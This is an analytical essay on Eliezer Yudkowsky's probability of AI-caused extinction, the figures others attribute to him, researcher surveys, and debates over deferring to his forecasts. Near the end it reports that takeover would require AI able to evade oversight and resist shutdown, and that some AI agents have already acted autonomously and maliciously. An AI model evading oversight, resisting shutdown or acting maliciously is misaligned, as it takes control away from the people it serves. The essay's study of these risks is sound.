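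He also objects that people who give the same number may have very different ideas about how AI works. A commenter compared them to two people at a party who have each averaged a list of figures and got seven, and who assume they agree though their lists may have nothing in common. People who give the same number may also mean different events by "doom". *In partial defence of p(doom)* answers that the number is a good way to start a conversation, since the natural next question is why. This helps if people do go on to ask why.

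His third objection is that he has only rough log-odds in his mind, and that forcing intuitions into that form may "do violence" to them. He has had similar concerns since at least 2008. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his advice from that year against using non-numerical methods to produce numerical probabilities: "Numbers should come from numbers."

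Another commenter, who had often seen him make this argument but had never seen a longer defense of it, thought that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives a 99% conditional probability, a 60% chance of a ban and an 80% overall risk has made a mistake, which they might never have noticed if they had said "almost certainly", "probably" and "very likely" instead.

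The roughness of an estimate is also a weaker reason to withhold it when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. If the odds are off by a factor of four in either direction, an estimate of 50% could mean anything from 20% to 80%, but an estimate of 99.5% could only mean 98% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky could say "above 98%" without claiming much precision.

Fourth, he says that most people have never had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that would make their number meaningful. This is probably true, and even a trained forecaster has no past results on extinction to learn from. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between 20% and 30%, but the difference between 1% and 80% is still informative. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes this point, and its writer admits to being badly calibrated. The objection also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky himself, who has written about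 calibration for years and was willing to give Christiano a minimum probability for the Mathematical Olympiad.

Finally, he thinks people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", and that this makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. *In partial defence of p(doom)* unintentionally gives him some support. It assumes that an employee of a leading AI company who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread complained that people with high and low numbers each treat the other side's number as a reason to ignore them. This seems to me a very clear case of sorting people into "us" and "them". It is his strongest point against asking for the number socially, though it is weaker when a reader asks the same thing about a book.

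One commenter challenged the whole list, writing that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate. The commenter found the refusal especially strange from someone as opinionated as Yudkowsky, whom they consider overconfident. They granted that timelines matter more for decisions, because the chance of takeover depends on what people decide.

The probability of extinction still matters for some choices. Yudkowsky himself told Egan that he would drop AI if the risk were below 1%. In the TED talk, he proposed that countries be willing to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored datacenter. Anyone considering that proposal has good reason to ask how likely he thinks extinction is without it.

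### The question he would ask instead

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, instead of their p(doom). His own answer at TED was a ban on large training runs, with governments tracking all sales of AI chips and monitoring every datacenter. A listener learns much more about his view from this answer than from 99.5%, since two people could give that number while one wants a treaty and the other thinks no treaty could work.

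Commenters found the question hard to interpret. One asked whether he meant a UN treaty, American regulation, or a policy that the leading companies' top staff would carry out. Others doubted that any policy is both necessary and sufficient, because if two different policies would each be enough, neither is necessary. In that case, it would make more sense to ask for a minimal sufficient policy.

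A bigger difficulty is the word "prevent". One commenter asked whether the policy should leave a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction, since no policy can guarantee survival. Another thought this was pedantic, because somebody who asks how to fix a door doesn't want the probability that a new hinge will work. But people know much more about fixing doors than about preventing extinction from AI. A third commenter compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. People choosing between such policies have to judge how much each would lower the risk, which brings back the probabilities Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.

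### Whether he can object after saying 99.5%

In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Roose's profile, Yudkowsky complains that people now exchange "probabilities of everybody dying" as they used to exchange timelines. He says that if the probability is large and the timing is unknown, people should deal with it and "stop making up these numbers."

This may be less inconsistent with the 99.5% he gave Roose than it sounds. He could have answered a reporter's question without thinking it a good one, and he had been advising against invented probabilities since 2008. But he doesn't avoid such numbers when they help his case. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote with Bensinger and others, quotes two p(doom)s from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, though both have all the faults Yudkowsky lists. Hinton first gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and later a figure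 of more than 50%.

His objections also give him little reason not to put a number on the book's claim, which already includes a condition and a definite event. Writing that everyone will die implies a probability close to 100%, and a reader can fairly ask whether he means 95% or 99.5%. If somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques and people survived, that would count ten times as heavily against 99.5% as against 95%. Yudkowsky can consistently refuse to give a single p(doom), but he has no good reason to refuse a range for the conditional probability.

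He kept to the conditional claim in 2026. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a January panel, describes him as maintaining that if anyone builds a "black-box superintelligence", everyone dies. Anders Sandberg, another panelist, thought that several layers of imperfect defenses might be enough.

Soares has been more willing than Yudkowsky to give overall odds. In October 2026, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. That forecast runs to 2036 and includes the chance that governments or companies stop in time. If he puts the probability of extinction at 99% given that superintelligence is built, he must also think it at least slightly more likely than not that somebody builds it by then. Yudkowsky may well agree, since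 he told the *Guardian* in 2024 that humanity might have two years left or ten, but he has not committed to Soares's odds.

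## How others quote his numbers and judge his forecasting record

Other people usually quote Yudkowsky's probability of doom as "above 95%", though he may not want to give a percentage himself. That figure appears in the best-known online table of p(doom) values, which volunteers maintain. In late 2026 the table listed 39 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at up to 99.999999%. Yudkowsky's entry has no deadline or definition of doom and, unlike most of the entries, no date.

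### Where "above 95%" came from

The volunteers' source is Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023). The volunteers date it 12 July 2023, but it came out on 7 December, so somebody probably misread the American date 12/07. According to a published summary of the article, Yudkowsky said that his number is higher than 95, but the summary doesn't quote him or mention when he said it. He may have given a journalist the number, or a journalist may have inferred it from his other statements.

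The figure is probably safe as a lower bound, since the 99.5% that Roose remembers is higher. Comparing it with the others in the table is misleading, because the people listed were answering different questions.

| Person | Figure in the table | Question behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade of 2026 |
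| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind | 50% | Doom if somebody creates superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5% to 50% | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | Doom within 100 years |

Christiano's exact figure was 46%, but he put the chance that most humans die at 20%, which is a better comparison for a forecast of extinction. Legg's entry is dated 2025 because a volunteer looked it up that year, but he gave the answer in 2011. The entry for Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, lists him at 10% to 90%. In the passage it relies on, he was saying that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of an AI takeover fell outside that range, which would include people like Yudkowsky.

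AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list that the research group last changed in December 2023, is more useful because it gives an event and a year for each estimate. It lists Yudkowsky's 2022 probability of AGI "killing literally everyone" as "~1", citing his essay "AGI Ruin". It lists Soares, who largely shares his views, at 77%, but for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Soares got that figure from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps, starting with the probability that anyone can build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. Carlsmith's own probabilities for the steps multiply to 5%.

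The same list shows how much one person's answer can depend on what it assumes. The researcher Adam Gleave gave 60% to 70% if nobody worked on safety, 30% to 40% with a middling effort and 10% to 20% with the best one. The list gives the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's figure as 2% in 2023, and the volunteers' table gives it as 5% to 50% in October 2026. The 2% was for extinction in which the current AI race plays a central part, while the later range covers many ways in which humans might doom themselves with AI's help, so the increase may not mean that he became more worried.

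PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, puts Yudkowsky second in its *List of p(doom) values*, below Yampolskiy and just above ten rounds of Russian roulette, which would kill a player about 84% of the time. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no deadline.

### 99.5%, 99.99% and 99.999%

People have also attributed more exact figures to him. One forum commenter said he put the chance of doom "well before 2050" at 99.5%. The commenter probably combined two separate remarks. Roose's anecdote includes the 99.5% figure but no deadline, and in 2021 Yudkowsky described his median date for AGI as "well before 2050". To be 99.5% sure of extinction by 2050, he would have to be at least that sure that AGI would arrive first, and he has never said so.

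Geoffrey Hinton gave a higher figure for Yudkowsky in a video, 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence". It doesn't give the correct number, and its objection doesn't rule out 99.5%, which allows 500 times as much chance of survival.

The 99.99% figure comes from the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, assumed that Yudkowsky believed "something like" it. Shah later said that he had heard the number second-hand, and that Yudkowsky might have been "excluding miracles". Another commenter guessed that his real figure was around 95%, and thought he used numbers like 99.99% for the case in which none of his claims is too pessimistic. The two can fit together. If he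 gave himself a 10% chance of being too pessimistic, and humanity a 50% chance of survival in that case, his overall p(doom) would be

0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 95%

Shah wanted a number because he was asking whether funders should move money from preventing pandemics to AI. If AI kills everyone, preventing a pandemic won't have saved the species, so Shah multiplied the value of biosecurity by the chance that humanity survives AI. Biosecurity then keeps 1/20 of its value at a p(doom) of 95%, 1/200 at 99.5% and 1/10,000 at 99.99%. At Shah's own p(doom), which was below 50%, it keeps more than half.

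Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that funders can't sensibly adopt Yudkowsky's view of the danger without also adopting his view of how little money can do about it. A worked example supports him. Suppose one project would remove a 2% risk that a pandemic kills everyone, and another would double the odds of surviving AI. At a p(doom) of 99.5%, the AI project adds nearly 50 times as much to humanity's chance of survival as the pandemic project. At 99.99%, both projects add far less, but the ratio is still nearly 50. The ratio is about 44 at 95% and 16 at 50%.

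The exact figure matters much more if an AI project would add a fixed amount to the chance of survival. A project that adds one percentage point is worth about 100 times as much as the pandemic project if the probability of doom is 99.5%, and about 5,000 times as much if it is 99.99%. So a funder who wants to act on Yudkowsky's number first has to decide what AI safety work can achieve.

### What surveys found

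Lists of named people mostly contain those who are famous or have strong opinions. Surveys choose people more systematically, and their results are much lower than Yudkowsky's figure. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years gave a mean answer of 14.4% and a median of 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone at the median would have to multiply their odds by 361 to reach 95%.

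The answers also depended on the wording. When the survey asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Logically, it can't be higher than the median for the broader question, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. These researchers know how to build AI, but many had probably never tried to estimate this before. Still, few of them dismissed the risk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites an earlier survey of 738 researchers, in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

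Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) covers people much closer to Yudkowsky. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were about 20% and 30%. The sample leans towards high estimates because people choose this work partly out of worry. Respondents from MIRI gave much higher answers than the rest.

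A commenter on Garfinkel's post used this survey to put Yudkowsky at 96% to 98%, because one anonymous respondent had given those two numbers along with remarks that the commenter thought sounded like him. Bensinger replied that he didn't know who had written them. Only five people who identified themselves as MIRI researchers had answered. Even if the commenter guessed correctly, the questions were about losing most of the future's value, which could happen without anyone dying.

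### The press in autumn 2026

For years journalists had treated high odds of extinction as Yudkowsky's personal message. Roose's 2025 profile, in DT Next's reprint, calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". A year later journalists were writing about extinction estimates from the people who build AI. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that spread widely, and Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction.

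Axios compared Hubinger's figure with those of Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The volunteers' table has Musk at 10% to 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%, so Hubinger looks typical of this group, though he would look optimistic next to Yudkowsky. The choice of comparison probably mattered more to general readers than the number, because 10% from someone at a leading AI company is harder to dismiss than 99.5% from a man who has campaigned against the technology for twenty years.

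On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would need to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios added that some AI agents had already acted autonomously and maliciously.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

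Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after "Death with Dignity" appeared in April 2022. He thought the people frightened by that post must have been relying on Yudkowsky's reputation, because the post contained few new arguments. Bensinger disagreed, pointing out that in the preceding months Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard.

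Garfinkel wanted people to keep considering Yudkowsky's views, but to give his risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's clearest evidence was the failed forecasts of 1999 and 2001, about nanotechnology and about Yudkowsky's own team building AGI. He also cited the team's programming language, Flare, which its creators promised would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

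Garfinkel also criticized Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement to find a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself and would then quickly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, which have mattered enormously since. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel called a dead end.

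In the main text, Garfinkel says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In a footnote, he quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks the forecast would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, and he is probably right, but his main text makes the forecast sound more definite than it was.

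Garfinkel's other examples depend on judging arguments. He thought the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, especially its reliance on a very sudden takeoff, and did not justify a p(doom) of around 50%. His own estimate for this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

He called the examples on his list cherry-picked, said a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. After the discussion he conceded that he had not properly defended his central claim about how much people should defer. He had originally wanted to argue that Yudkowsky made a dramatic, overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. Another commenter pointed out that the two clear failures came from the same early stage.

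Examples chosen this way can show that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong, but not how often, or whether he does worse than his peers. They are most useful against the claim Garfinkel says he kept hearing, that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record, because two confident predictions about transformative technology that failed are evidence against it.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He thought people should correct for this but still give Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight, because very few people have worked out a coherent view of AI. In his view, many who seem better calibrated have never made a large claim that could fail. He wrote that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker may still give unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk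 is 5% or 99%.

To show that the exact weight matters less than people think, Ngo took the example of funding an organization to improve Yudkowsky's health. He assumed that its value depends on a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely to be right and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. A funder who gives him no special weight uses roughly 0.1. Another funder assumes he is twice as confident as he should be, which cuts 0.9 to 0.45, and gives that number 30% of the weight:

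0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

So deferring to him a good deal only doubles the value of the grant. Shah objected that this calculation leaves out how much good the grant would do if Yudkowsky were right, which could be thousands of times more than the alternative. Shah is right about the omission, but the conclusion still doesn't follow in this example once it is corrected. If the grant is worthless when Yudkowsky is wrong, the two funders disagree only if it would do between about 5 and 10 times as much good as the alternative when Yudkowsky is right. Both would fund it above that range and neither would below it.

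Ngo (2022) went on to argue in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* that people should combine the advice of those they trust instead of averaging their probabilities. Suppose one adviser thinks you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance. Averaging their estimates suggests a fair chance of a fairly good time, but both would tell you not to put much effort into applying. Ngo concludes that new predictions that point in the right direction should count for more than precise calibration, because correcting an adviser's overconfidence often leaves the advice unchanged.

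This works well for choosing research topics, since someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 99% can both support more alignment research. It works less well for Yudkowsky's proposal to risk war over unmonitored datacenters, which someone at 99% might accept and someone at 5% might well refuse.

Ngo also noticed that people who report only their own view will look overconfident beside people who have adjusted for what others think. Hinton's own estimate is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10% to 20% after considering other people's opinions. Yudkowsky most likely reports an unadjusted estimate, in which case the fair comparison is with Hinton's higher figure.

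One commenter argued that Soares, who came to the field much later, had independently reached about the same p(doom). Another replied that nobody was likely to become head of MIRI without agreeing with Yudkowsky. Soares may have excellent reasons for his view, but someone deciding how much to defer shouldn't count the two men's estimates as separate evidence.

### Events since 2022

Yudkowsky has gained most by Ngo's standard. He gave the AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad a higher probability than Christiano did, and many more people inside the field now share his general worry. Irving's 50% and Hubinger's figure come from researchers who have worked at leading AI companies. The field's growing agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky helped spread the arguments that many of these people learned. The agreement also doesn't extend to his degree of confidence,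 since the odds of doom are 19 times as high at 95% as at 50%.

The 2008 scenario has done worse. Large companies built the leading systems with vast amounts of data and computing power, and AI became a major industry well before anyone had a superintelligence. Several companies have also stayed close together, whereas the scenario had the basement team leaving everyone else behind. A sudden jump could still happen, so only his account of what would come before it has clearly failed.

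Nobody can score the extinction forecast yet. Someone who gives superintelligence a 99% chance of killing everyone and someone who gives it a 5% chance would both expect people to be alive in December 2026 if nobody had built it.
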